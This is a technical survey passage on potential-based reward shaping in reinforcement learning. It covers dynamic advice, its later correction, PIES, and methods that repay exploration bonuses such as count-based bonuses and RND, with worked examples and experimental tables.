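Because of the minus sign, recommended actions get negative potentials. If an agent earns an advice reward of 1 at every step of an endless task and γ is 0.9, the potential settles at −10. The shaping reward at each step is then 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, as intended. When the next state or action varies, the shaping reward on a single step can differ from A(s, a), but the differences average to zero.

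The potential measures how much advice reward the agent's current policy will collect, so it has to be updated as the policy changes, and quickly enough to stay accurate. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore required the main learning rate α to become negligible compared with β. They used existing results on learning at two speeds to argue that both tables converge.

To show that the optimal policy survives, they extended Devlin and Kudenko's sum from states to state-action pairs. On a trajectory that starts at time 0, every potential cancels except the first, so

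shaped Q*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ₀(s, a).

A biased greedy choice that adds the initial potential Φ₀ would correct for this start term. If Φ₀ is zero everywhere, the agent can choose greedily as usual. On this account, dynamic advice would be as simple to use as a potential over states.

### Two tests with good advice

The first test was a small version of the bicycle problem. The agent started in the top left corner of a 20 by 20 grid and received a reward only for reaching the bottom right corner. Episodes lasted at most 10,000 steps. The advice assigned a reward of 1 to every move right or down. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained Sarsa agents for 100 episodes in each of 50 runs, with a discount factor of 0.99.

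When they added the advice directly to the task reward, the agent found a loop that let it keep collecting points, and it took longer to reach the goal as training went on. With the same advice in potential form, the agent learned significantly faster than one without advice. They left out a comparison with a fixed potential that rises towards the goal, noting that such a potential does better at first because the agent doesn't have to learn it.

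The second test was cart-pole, a pole-balancing task, with episodes of up to 10,000 steps. The advice gave a reward of 0.1 for pushing the cart towards the side the pole was leaning to. The table shows the average number of steps the agents lasted in the last tenth of training. The first results column uses the discount factor that worked best for each method, and the second uses 0.8 for all methods.

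| Method | Best discount factor | Steps with best discount | Steps with discount 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.8 | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Advice added to the task reward | 0.99 | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice reward used as the potential | 0.99 | 8,618 | 80 |
| Fixed potential based on the pole's angle | 0.99 | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Dynamic potential-based advice | 0.4 | 9,982 | 8,662 |

Dynamic advice did best in both columns, although a shared discount factor of 0.8 was far from the best setting for three of the other methods. Adding the advice directly to the reward also worked well. Harutyunyan and colleagues explain that looping to collect the advice reward does little harm when the aim of the task is to keep going as long as possible.

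The advice was helpful in both tests, so neither could show whether an agent with dynamic advice would recover if the advice were misleading, the case in which a guarantee of invariance matters most.

### The start term is the current potential

The calculation behind the claim is correct for a decision at time 0, but the agent makes only its first decision then. Behboudian and colleagues repeated the calculation for a decision at any time t. All later potentials cancel as before. If the end term vanishes, this leaves, for every policy π,

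shaped Q^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a).

The start term is the action's potential at the moment of choice. Starting the table at zero makes this term harmless only for the first decision. As the agent learns from the advice, the potentials of different actions diverge, so different amounts are subtracted from their Q-values. In Devlin and Kudenko's theorem, the start term is also a current potential, but it depends only on the state and is therefore the same for every action.

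The wait-or-finish problem shows the damage this can do. Suppose bad advice gives a reward of 0.5 for waiting and 0 for finishing. If the agent always waits, the potential of waiting satisfies Φ = −0.5 + 0.9Φ, so it converges to −5, while the potential of finishing stays at 0. In the original problem, waiting is worth 0 to this agent and finishing is worth 1. With shaping, waiting is worth 0 + 5 = 5 and finishing is still worth 1, so a greedy agent keeps waiting.

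An agent that starts with the right behavior, nearly always finishing and only occasionally exploring by waiting, doesn't keep it. The potential of waiting converges to −0.5, so the shaped value of waiting is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, again higher than 1.

| What the agent usually does | Potential of waiting | Shaped value of waiting | Shaped value of finishing | Value of waiting with the current potential added back |
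|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | −0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Wait | −5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the current potential back, as in the last column, restores the original values, so finishing has the higher value in both rows. Behboudian and colleagues proposed this correction to dynamic advice, which makes the biased greedy choice with Φₜ instead of Φ₀.

In the same example, starting the potential at zero keeps the value of waiting forever correct at the first step, but not later. Suppose β is 0.1 and the agent always waits. The potential of waiting falls from 0 to −0.05, then to about −0.1, and continues towards −5. The first wait earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−0.05) − 0 = −0.045. The shaping reward stays negative for nine waits and then rises towards 0.5. Discounted back to the start, the early losses exactly cancel the later gains, so waiting forever is correctly worth 0. After 23 waits, however,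 the losses are in the past, and waiting forever from then on is worth 1.03, which is more than the agent would get by finishing.

This delay may be why the method did well in the 20 by 20 grid. Suppose an agent at the right-hand edge keeps trying to move right and stays where it is. If the advice is added directly to the reward, the agent receives 1 for each attempt from the start. With dynamic advice and the learning rate used in that test, it would receive negative shaping rewards for about the first 95 attempts, and could easily stop repeating the move before those rewards became positive.

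### An argument that needs no time index

The same conclusion follows more directly from a result by Harutyunyan and colleagues. They showed that once the potential has converged, the shaping reward for an action equals the advice reward on average. The agent then learns from the task reward plus the advice, as if the designer had never introduced a potential. In the wait-or-finish problem, adding 0.5 directly to the reward for waiting makes waiting forever worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, the same value as under dynamic advice.

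A method that can reproduce any advice reward cannot also preserve the optimal policy for every choice of advice. If it could, adding arbitrary bonuses to a task would never change the optimal policy, and the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell would be unnecessary.

### Good and bad advice in a four-square grid

Behboudian and colleagues first repeated the 2015 grid test and ran a slightly different version of cart-pole. Dynamic advice again sped up learning when the advice was good. They then tested bad advice in a 2 by 2 grid, where the agent received 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The discount factor was 0.3, episodes lasted at most 100 steps, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. A good adviser gave 1 for moves towards the goal, and a bad adviser gave 1 for moves away from it.

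| Method | Bad advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Original dynamic advice | Did not converge to the optimal policy | Not the failing case |
| Corrected dynamic advice | Reached the optimal policy | Reached it, but more slowly than without advice |

The bad advice misleads the original method by rewarding a loop. An agent next to the goal can step away, collect 1 from the adviser, step back and repeat. Earning 1 on every second move is worth 1 / (1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, compared with 1 for entering the goal. Behboudian and colleagues raised the initial share of random actions from 10 to 30 and then 50 per cent, but the original method still missed the optimal policy.

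Good advice creates no such conflict for the original method. The final move into the goal earns 1 from the task and 1 from the adviser, and no detour earns close to 2. The correction therefore causes the slow learning under good advice.

### Why the correction slows learning

In *Policy invariant explicit shaping*, the journal version of the work, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to potentials that keep falling. With good advice, the potential of one recommended action was −0.09 after 10 episodes, −0.56 after 30 and −0.97 after 60. The agent learned its Q-values from shaping rewards that used the earlier, higher potentials, but when it chose an action, it added the latest, lowest potential to them. The recommended actions therefore looked worse than they were until the potentials levelled off at around episode 50.

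The regrouping that turned fixed look-ahead advice into initial Q-values makes this explanation exact. Let W(s, a) be the sum Q(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a), which the corrected agent uses to choose. Each step changes both parts of the sum, so W(s, a) changes by

α [r + γW(s', a') − W(s, a)] + β [−A(s, a) + γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)].

The first part is the ordinary Sarsa update for an agent without advice. The second is the update to the potential, which at the start of training is −βA(s, a), so following the advice lowers an action's score. In the good-advice test β was 0.1, so taking the first recommended move lowered that action's score by 0.1.

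The second part fades as the potential converges, leaving an ordinary Sarsa agent that started poorly. The advice can't help, even in principle, because its only effect on the agent's choices is a temporary push in the wrong direction. By the same formula, bad advice should at first push the agent away from bad actions.

### Keeping the advice out of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping or PIES, adds no shaping reward at all. The agent again keeps two tables. Q learns from the task reward alone. Φ learns from the advice reward, and in the version in Behboudian and colleagues' fuller account it does so without the minus sign, so it estimates how much advice reward lies ahead. The agent combines them only when it chooses an action:

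π(s) = argmax over a of [Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a)]

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. The designer picks the constant C.

With accurate values and ξ = 1, this sum equals the shaped Q-value that the original dynamic method learns in a single table. PIES therefore begins with the same bias towards the advice. Because the advice has its own table, the agent can phase it out without changing what it has learned about the task.

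After C episodes the advice no longer affects the agent's choices, and the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner. It converges to the optimal policy under Sarsa's usual conditions, which include continuing to try every action while the share of random actions shrinks to zero. Until then, its policy is not guaranteed to be good. Forbes and colleagues add that the weight should reach zero early enough for the agent to recover from bad advice. They also note that finishing on the task reward alone is sufficient but not necessary to preserve the optimal policy.

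In the wait-or-finish problem, when the advice gives 0.5 for waiting, the advice table's value for waiting is 0.5 if the agent usually finishes and 5 if it usually waits. The agent prefers waiting in the first case if 0.9 + 0.5ξ is above 1, and in the second if 5ξ is above 1. Both conditions hold when ξ is above 0.2. The agent follows the bad advice for about 40 episodes with C = 50 and about four with C = 5.

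This assumes the episodes end. The weight falls only between episodes, so it would never fall if the agent waited forever. Random exploration or a time limit has to end the episode before the weight can fall.

### What the tests of PIES showed

In the 2 by 2 grid, PIES reached the optimal policy with the bad adviser and learned slightly faster with the good one. The gain was small because an agent without advice also needs only a few episodes there. Behboudian and colleagues tried values of C from 5 to 50 and found that 5 worked best for bad advice and 50 for good advice. Even with C = 50 and bad advice, the agent found the optimal policy soon after the bias was gone.

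They then tested good advice in three larger tasks: the 20 by 20 grid, cart-pole and mountain car. In all three, PIES learned faster than both Sarsa without advice and corrected dynamic advice. The best values of C were 100, 200 and 500. In mountain car, 500 was the largest value they tried, so a slower decay might have worked better. They did not test bad advice in these tasks, so the evidence that PIES recovers from it comes from a grid with four squares.

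Earlier work on human feedback had similar results. Behboudian and colleagues report that Knox and Stone compared several ways of combining a person's feedback with the task reward, including adding it to the reward, adding it to the Q-values, and using it only to influence which action the agent chooses. The last method was the best or among the best in Knox and Stone's studies. Their system predicted the person's immediate feedback, whereas PIES estimates the total advice reward that will follow an action.

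### Deciding how long to trust the advice

The best C depends on whether the advice is good, which the designer usually doesn't know beforehand. In *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) let the agent learn whether it is good during training. At the start of each episode, the agent decides whether to act on its own Q-values or on the values it has learned from the advice. This is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the results how good each one is.

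Ordinary bandit methods assume that the average payoff of each option stays fixed. Here the agent's own policy starts badly and improves, so a method that looks only at past returns can settle on mediocre advice. Satsangi and Behboudian proposed three remedies:

- Lazy PIES picks either option with equal probability until the advice has the lower average return, then drops the advice for good.
- Racing PIES also alternates at random, but it predicts future returns and drops the advice only when it is confident that the agent's own policy will do better.
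- UCB-PIES always picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate of future returns.

The last two predict returns with a small neural network that can only forecast improvement. In a simple test, one option gave a constant average reward of 0.5, while the other's reward rose slowly from zero to a ceiling between 0.05 and 0.95. A standard method, which mostly picks the option that has done best so far, stayed with the constant option even when the other would have overtaken it. UCB-PIES found the better option in all four versions of the test.

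They also tested three kinds of advice in a 20 by 20 grid where reaching the goal gave a reward of 100. Good advice rewarded moves towards the goal, and adversarial advice rewarded the opposite moves. Friendly advice led the agent to a nearer exit with a reward of only 5. The standard bandit method kept following the friendly advice. UCB-PIES recovered the optimal policy almost as quickly as an agent without advice, and Racing PIES took longer. The adversarial advice briefly distracted both, but Lazy PIES dropped it from the start. All three PIES methods learned faster with good advice.

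The methods that use predictions make two strong assumptions, that each option's expected return never falls and that it doesn't depend on how often the agent picks the other option. The second is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the advice, which is to give the agent experience that improves its own policy. Lazy PIES needs neither assumption, but it can spend half its episodes on poor advice for a long time because early failures keep the agent's own average return low.

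### Methods that relied on the 2015 claim

Before the error became known, other researchers had used dynamic advice as a safe way to include knowledge of uncertain quality. In *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Suay, Brys and colleagues inferred a reward function from human demonstrations and used it in two ways. Static IRL Shaping uses the inferred reward of a state as a fixed potential. Dynamic IRL Shaping treats the inferred reward as advice and learns a potential from it by the 2015 method. They wrote that the agent would eventually learn the task even from suboptimal demonstrations, because potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy.

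The correction affects only the dynamic version. The static version uses an ordinary state potential, so the original theorem covers it if the potential at the end of an episode meets the usual condition. In the dynamic version, the shaping reward converges on average to the inferred reward, so errors in the demonstrations can change which policy is best.

Their experiments are still good evidence of faster learning, but they don't test the guarantee. In a maze with ten suboptimal demonstrations, agents with either the static or the dynamic version collected significantly more reward over 150 episodes than agents without shaping. The dynamic version had the lowest average score of the five methods in the final episode, but the differences were not statistically significant. In a version of Super Mario Bros, the dynamic version collected the most reward over 20,000 episodes, about 25.7 million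 points compared with 22.3 million for the static version and 20.1 million without shaping. Final scores for these three methods did not differ significantly.

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, applied dynamic advice to an agent that already had a policy from a related task. The advice reward for an action is the probability that the old policy would choose it. They presented the convergence guarantees of potential-based shaping as a theoretical basis for the method. They also tried using these probabilities directly as a fixed potential, but this worked less well.

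One of their tests transferred a policy from ordinary mountain car to a version in which the car can drive in two horizontal directions. Transfer sped up learning even when the old policy came from only 25 episodes of training and was far from optimal. In that case, another method that sometimes follows the old policy directly did worse than no transfer.

The corrected theory nevertheless predicts a problem if training continues long enough. Each step in this task gives a reward of -1, and the advice adds up to 1 for copying the old policy. Once the potential has converged, a step that earns the full advice reward has a net reward of zero on average, so the agent no longer has a reason to reach the goal quickly.

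## Exploration bonuses that are paid back before the episode ends

An agent without advice from a designer, a demonstration or an old policy can give itself extra reward, for example whenever it reaches a state it has rarely seen. This intrinsic reward, or exploration bonus, is useful in tasks where random actions almost never lead to a task reward. Like dynamic advice, it can change the optimal policy. Two methods from 2024, potential-based intrinsic motivation and generalized reward matching, let the agent collect its bonuses but subtract them, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends.

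### Visit counts and random network distillation

The simplest bonus depends on n, the number of times the agent has visited a state. Common choices are 1/n and 1/√n, which shrink as the state becomes familiar. Counting fails when the agent observes images, because it may never see exactly the same image twice. Pseudo-counts instead use a model that estimates how probable each observation is. The change in that probability after the agent sees the observation again gives an effective count.

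Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced counting with a prediction problem. They set up a neural network f with random weights and never train it. Another network, f̂, learns to reproduce the outputs of f on the observations the agent has collected. The bonus for arriving in s' is the remaining error:

‖f̂(s') − f(s')‖²

The predictor's error tends to be small for observations that resemble its training data and larger for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training images of that digit increased.

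The next experiments used random network distillation (RND) in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Agents trained with PPO reached an average score of 8,152 with the bonus and 2,497 without it. Agents that received only the bonus still found more than half of the rooms on the first level.

### How a bonus changes the best policy

Suppose that in the wait-or-finish problem each return to S earns a bonus of 0.35/n, where n counts the visits to S in the current episode. Starting in S counts as the first visit, so the first wait earns 0.35/2 = 0.175 and the second about 0.117. Finishing at once is worth 1, waiting once 1.075, waiting twice 1.09 and waiting three times 1.08, so the best plan is now to wait twice. The count restarts with every episode, so the incentive to wait doesn't shrink as training goes on.

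An exploration bonus based on counts kept across all of training fades over time. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends bonuses that fall to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, because a bonus that persists can bias the trained policy.

Some bonuses for prediction errors never fade. An agent that earns a bonus for each mistake in predicting its next observation may stay in front of a television showing random static, because it never stops making mistakes there. Burda and colleagues found a natural case of this noisy-television problem in Montezuma's Revenge. In their version of the game, the agent's previous action sometimes repeats in place of the one it has just chosen, so an agent at the edge of a room can't predict whether its next step will take it into the next room. Agents with this kind of bonus went back and forth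 between two rooms and scored only 400.

RND was meant to avoid this problem. The output of f depends only on the observation, so the predictor's target is not random. But if the agent sees the static, each visit produces a new image that the predictor has never trained on. In the experiments in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), RND failed in this situation in the same way as the older prediction-error bonuses. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), RND agents spent roughly two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as agents trained with a rival method. The effect on the task was milder, with success falling by about 11 per cent with RND and 8 per cent with the rival method.

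*CIG* (2026) describes test environments in which the agent can even control the television. A particular action changes the random picture, so the agent can produce novelty at any time. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still considers robust exploration around such distractions an open problem. It proposes rewarding improvement in prediction instead of prediction error, since no agent can get better at predicting pure noise.

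Even without a television, Burda and colleagues noticed that RND agents began taking risks once they had collected the game rewards they had learned to get. The agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because dangerous situations are rare in their experience and so remain novel. A bonus also doesn't guarantee useful exploration. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), every policy that maximises a count-based bonus over 64 or more steps skips a useful inspection.

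### Why a fixed potential over states does not fit

With a fixed state potential, every wait in S would give the same shaping reward, 0.9Φ(S) − Φ(S) = −0.1Φ(S). The count bonus is 0.175 for the first wait and 0.117 for the second, so no value of Φ(S) can reproduce both.

Other bonuses depend on more of the past. E3B is a bonus for novelty within an episode. It pays

φ(oₜ)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(oₜ),

where φ(oₜ) is a vector of learned features of the current observation. The matrix C adds up the products φφᵀ for all earlier observations in the episode, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The bonus is large when the current features point in a direction that the earlier ones hardly covered. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that E3B is not potential-based and may therefore alter the optimal policy. RND draws on a longer history still,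 because the predictor's weights reflect everything it has trained on since the first episode.

A designer can avoid the problem by deriving the bonus from a potential from the start. The method in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) learns a task-related distance between states, derives a potential from it, and uses the discounted change in that potential as the bonus. Because the distance changes during training, the conditions for changing potentials apply. This approach requires a new bonus, so it doesn't fix those already in use.

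### A potential that can depend on anything

In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to convert existing bonuses. Forbes and Roberts (2024) had already published the idea in a two-page paper, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Intrinsic Motivation (Student Abstract)*.

Let an episode have N steps, numbered from 0 to N − 1, and let Φₜ be the potential at step t. It may depend on anything, including earlier actions, earlier episodes or the weights of a neural network. The shaping reward is γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ. From step t onwards, the discounted shaping rewards telescope as usual and leave

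γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ.

Shaping preserves the optimal policies if, at every step t, the expected value of this expression is the same for every action the agent could take. Forbes and colleagues call this the boundary condition. Earlier methods typically satisfied it by making the start term independent of the action and setting the terminal potential to zero. The condition also holds when both terms vary with the action, as long as the variations cancel.

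### Paying back on the last step

Any bonus already has the form of a potential difference. Let Fₜ be the bonus at step t, and let Uₜ be the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. Then

Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁,

which is the shaping formula with Φₜ = −Uₜ. This potential depends on the future, but the program never has to compute it, because all it pays out is Fₜ.

So far the bonus is the same as before and can still change the optimum. No bonuses remain after the last step, so Φ_N is zero and the boundary expression equals Uₜ, the bonuses still to come. These clearly depend on what the agent does. Forbes and colleagues fix this by changing only the final potential, to Φ_N = −U₀/γᴺ. The converted bonus F' is then

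- before the last step: F'ₜ = Fₜ
- on the last step: F' = −Σ Fₙ/γᴺ⁻¹⁻ⁿ, where n runs from 0 to N − 2.

In potential-based intrinsic motivation, the agent collects its bonuses as usual until the last step. At that step it gets no new bonus, and the program subtracts all the earlier ones, each divided by γ once for every step since the agent received it.

In a three-step episode with a discount factor of 0.9 and a bonus of 1 on the first step, the program subtracts 1/0.9², or about 1.23, on the third step. Discounted to the start of the episode, that penalty is −0.9² × 1/0.9² = −1, which cancels the bonus.

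The proof adds up the converted bonuses from any step t, discounted to that step. Each bonus still to come before the last step contributes γⁿ⁻ᵗFₙ. The final penalty contributes −γⁿ⁻ᵗFₙ for every bonus in the episode except the one withheld on the last step. The future bonuses cancel, which leaves

−Σ Fₙ/γᵗ⁻ⁿ, where n runs from 0 to t − 1.

This is a deduction for the bonuses the agent has already received, and it is the conversion's only effect on the return from step t. The deduction grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step, which exactly offsets the discounting, so the agent can't reduce it by ending the episode earlier or later.

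The last assumption is that no earlier bonus depends on the action the agent now chooses, so the debt is the same whichever action it takes. Forbes and colleagues call a bonus future-agnostic if its value at a step doesn't depend on actions taken after that step. Every action in a given situation then carries the same debt, and the actions keep their original ranking.

Bahrpeyma writes that the assumption requires the total discounted bonus not to depend on the agent's actions. The converted bonuses meet this requirement because their total is always zero. But the original bonuses can have very different totals under different policies, as they do in the wait-or-finish problem.

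| Plan | No bonus | Bonus of 0.35/n | Bonus of 0.35/n, repaid on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait once, then finish | 0.9 | 1.075 | 0.9 |
| Wait twice, then finish | 0.81 | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The proof requires every episode to end, so it doesn't cover the agent in the last row, which never finishes and so never has its bonuses subtracted. Here that agent still does worse than one that finishes at once, but with a bonus of 0.6/n, waiting for ever would be worth 1.04 and would be the best plan. A time limit is enough to fix this, provided the program also makes the subtraction when time runs out.

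Most exploration bonuses are positive, so the agent receives small rewards throughout the episode and one large penalty at the end. Early in training, it may learn to assign low values to states near the end, even though the goal is often among them. Forbes and colleagues therefore proposed a normalised version, which gives the agent Fₜ − F̄ on each step before the last, where F̄ is the average bonus in training so far. The last step cancels these adjusted bonuses, so the expected bonus is about zero on every step. The same proof applies because Fₜ − F̄ is also a future-agnostic bonus, as long as the average excludes bonuses from later in the episode.

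### Paying back on any schedule

In a follow-up, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, allowed repayment at any time. Their generalized reward matching uses a matching function m(t, i), the share of the bonus from step i that the program takes back at step t. The converted bonus is

F'ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ m(t, i) Fᵢ, where i runs from 0 to t.

The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, so that the program takes back every bonus in full. And m(t, i) must be zero whenever i is later than t, so that the program never takes back a bonus before giving it.

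To see why this works, follow a single bonus Fᵢ. If the program takes back a share of it at step j, the deduction is γⁱ⁻ʲm(j, i)Fᵢ. Discounted to step t, that is

γʲ⁻ᵗ × γⁱ⁻ʲm(j, i)Fᵢ = γⁱ⁻ᵗm(j, i)Fᵢ.

The discounting no longer depends on the repayment date j, so only the shares matter. A bonus that the agent receives at step t or later adds γⁱ⁻ᵗFᵢ, and its repayments subtract the same total, so its net contribution is zero. A bonus from before step t contributes only the amount not yet repaid. If the bonuses are future-agnostic, that amount is fixed before the agent chooses its action at step t, so it is again the same for every action.

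The three-step episode shows some of the possible schedules.

| Schedule | First step | Second step | Third step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repayment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All on the last step | 1 | 0 | −1.23 | 0 |
| All after one step | 1 | −1.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Half on each later step | 1 | −0.56 | −0.62 | 0 |

Potential-based intrinsic motivation takes back all the bonuses on the last step. In their experiments, Forbes and colleagues instead took back each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps, and took back any that remained on the last step. The repaired look-back advice does the same with a D of 1. A fixed delay also prevents agents from keeping their bonuses by waiting forever, because the program takes back each bonus after D steps whether or not the episode ends.

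Two misprints could cause errors when implementing these formulas. In the follow-up paper, the matching function for a fixed delay omits the bonus from step N − D, although the explicit reward formula beside it is correct. In the 2025 restatement of potential-based intrinsic motivation by Forbes and colleagues, one formula divides each repayment by γ one extra time. In the three-step episode, that would make the penalty 1.37 instead of 1.23 and leave the agent with a discounted loss of 0.11.

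### How general the form is

Forbes and colleagues also claimed a converse, that generalized reward matching can express every potential-based shaping reward that preserves the optimal policies. To derive a suitable bonus from the desired shaping reward, their proof divides by 1 − m(t, t), the share of the bonus that the program doesn't subtract immediately. This share must therefore be above zero at every step, but it can't be above zero on the last step because there is no later step at which to subtract it.

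The problem goes beyond the method of proof, because no matching function can exactly reproduce ordinary shaping in the wait-or-finish problem with Φ(S) = 5. Generalized reward matching always gives a discounted total of zero over a whole episode. When the terminal potential is zero, ordinary shaping gives a total of −Φ(s₀), which is −5 in this problem.

For ordinary shaping the difference is harmless, because the start state is fixed before the agent acts. If the program adds Φ(s₀) to the first shaping reward, the discounted total becomes zero, and repaying the earlier shaping rewards on the last step gives the same final shaping reward as before. With Φ(S) = 5 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that waits once and then finishes receives −0.5 + 5 = 4.5 and then −5, which repays the 4.5 because 4.5/0.9 = 5. The converse therefore holds for ordinary shaping up to a constant that depends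 on the start state.

Not every potential that meets the boundary condition can be written in reward-matching form. The condition concerns averages, so it allows a random end term like the one in Devlin and Kudenko's maze, while reward matching cancels exactly on every trajectory. Bonuses that preserve the optimum without using potentials also can't be written in this form. Forbes and colleagues later gave the example of a bonus equal to the task reward. It doubles every return and so doesn't change the ranking of policies, but its total depends on what the agent does.

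### A key, a door and a count bonus

Both 2024 papers tested the conversions in DoorKey, an 8 by 8 grid in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent sees at most 7 by 7 squares in front of it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and an episode stops after 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of visits to a square in the current episode, counted separately depending on whether the agent holds the key. The agents trained for 10 million steps with PPO and a network with memory.

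Forbes and colleagues worked out when this bonus makes stalling worthwhile. An agent one step from the goal that spends an extra step on a square it has visited once gains α/2 from the bonus and loses 1 − γ through the delay. Stalling is worthwhile with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, where the agent gains 0.0125 and loses 0.005, but not with α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, where it gains 0.0025 and loses 0.01. The table gives the average episode length after training for both settings and the training time for the first.

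| Bonus | Steps per episode, stalling does not pay | Steps per episode, stalling pays | Training steps to converge, stalling pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | Did not converge | – |
| Raw | 37.3 | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| Repaid on the last step | 37.1 | Did not converge | – |
| Repaid on the last step, normalised | 36.4 | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 37.4 | 37.6 | 1.18 million |
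| Repaid after 10 steps, normalised | 36.8 | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| Repaid after 1 step | 36.2 | 35.7 | 5.86 million |
| Repaid after 1 step, normalised | 36.9 | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

Where agents could gain reward by stalling, those with the raw bonus took 62 steps to finish an episode and those that repaid it after 10 steps took about 38, as the theory predicts. Agents with normalised repayment on the last step still took 51, although this method has the same optimal policies as the other conversions. Forbes and colleagues suggest that repayment this late can mislead the agent so much that it doesn't reach the optimal policy in reasonable time.

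Repaying after one step has a different weakness, in that it discourages the agent from staying in unfamiliar areas. Neighbouring steps often earn similar bonuses, and the agent then receives roughly F − F/γ, which is slightly negative and becomes more so where the bonus is high. In a third setting, with α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, the version without normalisation did not converge.

When an agent gains nothing by stalling, converting the bonus prevents a problem that would rarely arise. Training took 1.46 million steps with the raw bonus, 1.67 million with normalised repayment on the last step, and 2.95 million with no bonus. Final episode lengths differed by about one step. The significance tests use the last 1,000 data points from training, so they probably understate how much results vary between training runs.

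### Cliff walking with a bonus that refuses to fade

The other test was cliff walking, where the agent crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff. The reward is −1 for each move, −100 for falling off the cliff and 100 for reaching the goal. The best route takes 13 moves. Tabular Q-learning can solve this without a bonus, so the experiment tested whether an unhelpful bonus would do harm. To keep the bonus from disappearing, Forbes and colleagues gave the RND predictor a very low learning rate and multiplied its error by 1,000.

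In the first paper, agents trained for 4,000 episodes. Neither the raw bonus nor its unnormalised conversion led them to the goal, while the normalised conversion did as well as no bonus. In the follow-up, agents trained for 5,000 episodes, and the share of random actions fell much faster. Agents without a bonus found the best route after about 500 episodes, and those with normalised conversions converged at a similar rate. This time the raw bonus only delayed learning, and agents with it reached comparable returns after about 4,000 episodes. In the final test, only agents with no bonus and those that gave it back after one step reached the goal in 13 moves in every run.

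The bonus persisted because Forbes and colleagues had slowed the predictor down. They call the delay a textbook case of the noisy-television problem, but this grid contains no randomness, so the experiment is better evidence about persistent bonuses in general.

Both papers also test a version 50 squares long, where a bonus should help the agent find the distant goal. The first paper reported that no method learned a stable route within 10,000 episodes, though agents using the normalised conversion earned significantly more reward than agents with no bonus. In the follow-up, all eight methods, including Q-learning without a bonus, came within about one step of the best route. The papers list the same settings for this test, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The later result removes the main evidence that the conversion speeds up learning here.

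### Which bonuses ignore the future

Count bonuses are future-agnostic, because a count includes only visits that have already happened. The E3B formula also uses only current and earlier observations. Forbes and colleagues classify RND and most other published bonuses as future-agnostic too. Their main exception is empowerment, which rewards states where the agent's actions strongly influence what happens next, and so depends partly on future actions. Look-ahead advice is not future-agnostic either, because the reward for a step includes the potential of the next action.

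RND as Burda and colleagues published it doesn't strictly meet the assumption either. Their program collects 128 steps at a time, then divides the bonuses by a running estimate of their spread. That estimate already includes all 128 steps, so a large bonus late in the batch slightly reduces the earlier ones. The effect should be small once the estimate covers many batches, and fixing the scale before each batch begins avoids it.

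A stronger dependence on the future can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose a program that calculates bonuses in hindsight gives a bonus of 1 for the first wait in the wait-or-finish problem if the agent finishes on the next step, and nothing otherwise. Once the agent has waited, finishing is worth 1 − 1/0.9, or about −0.11, because it triggers a deduction that cancels the bonus. Waiting again before finishing is worth 0.9, so the agent puts off finishing. Measured from the start of the episode, every plan still has its correct value. For instance, waiting once is worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 0.9. The 2015 invariance claim for dynamic advice had the same flaw, since it was correct only for the first decision.

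### When the bonus model keeps learning

The RND predictor trains after each batch of 128 steps, so it changes between episodes and often within them. The proof still holds because it uses only the amounts the agent received, which cancel by the end of the episode regardless of which version of the predictor produced them.

The program must therefore store each bonus and use the stored value when it subtracts the bonus later. Suppose the agent receives 1 for its first wait and finishes two steps later. By then, training has reduced the predictor's error for the same observation to 0.6. If the program recalculates the bonus and subtracts 0.6/0.81, the agent keeps 0.4 in discounted terms. Waiting twice and then finishing is worth 0.81 + 0.4 = 1.21, which is better than finishing at once. Time-stamping potentials helps avoid the same mistake.

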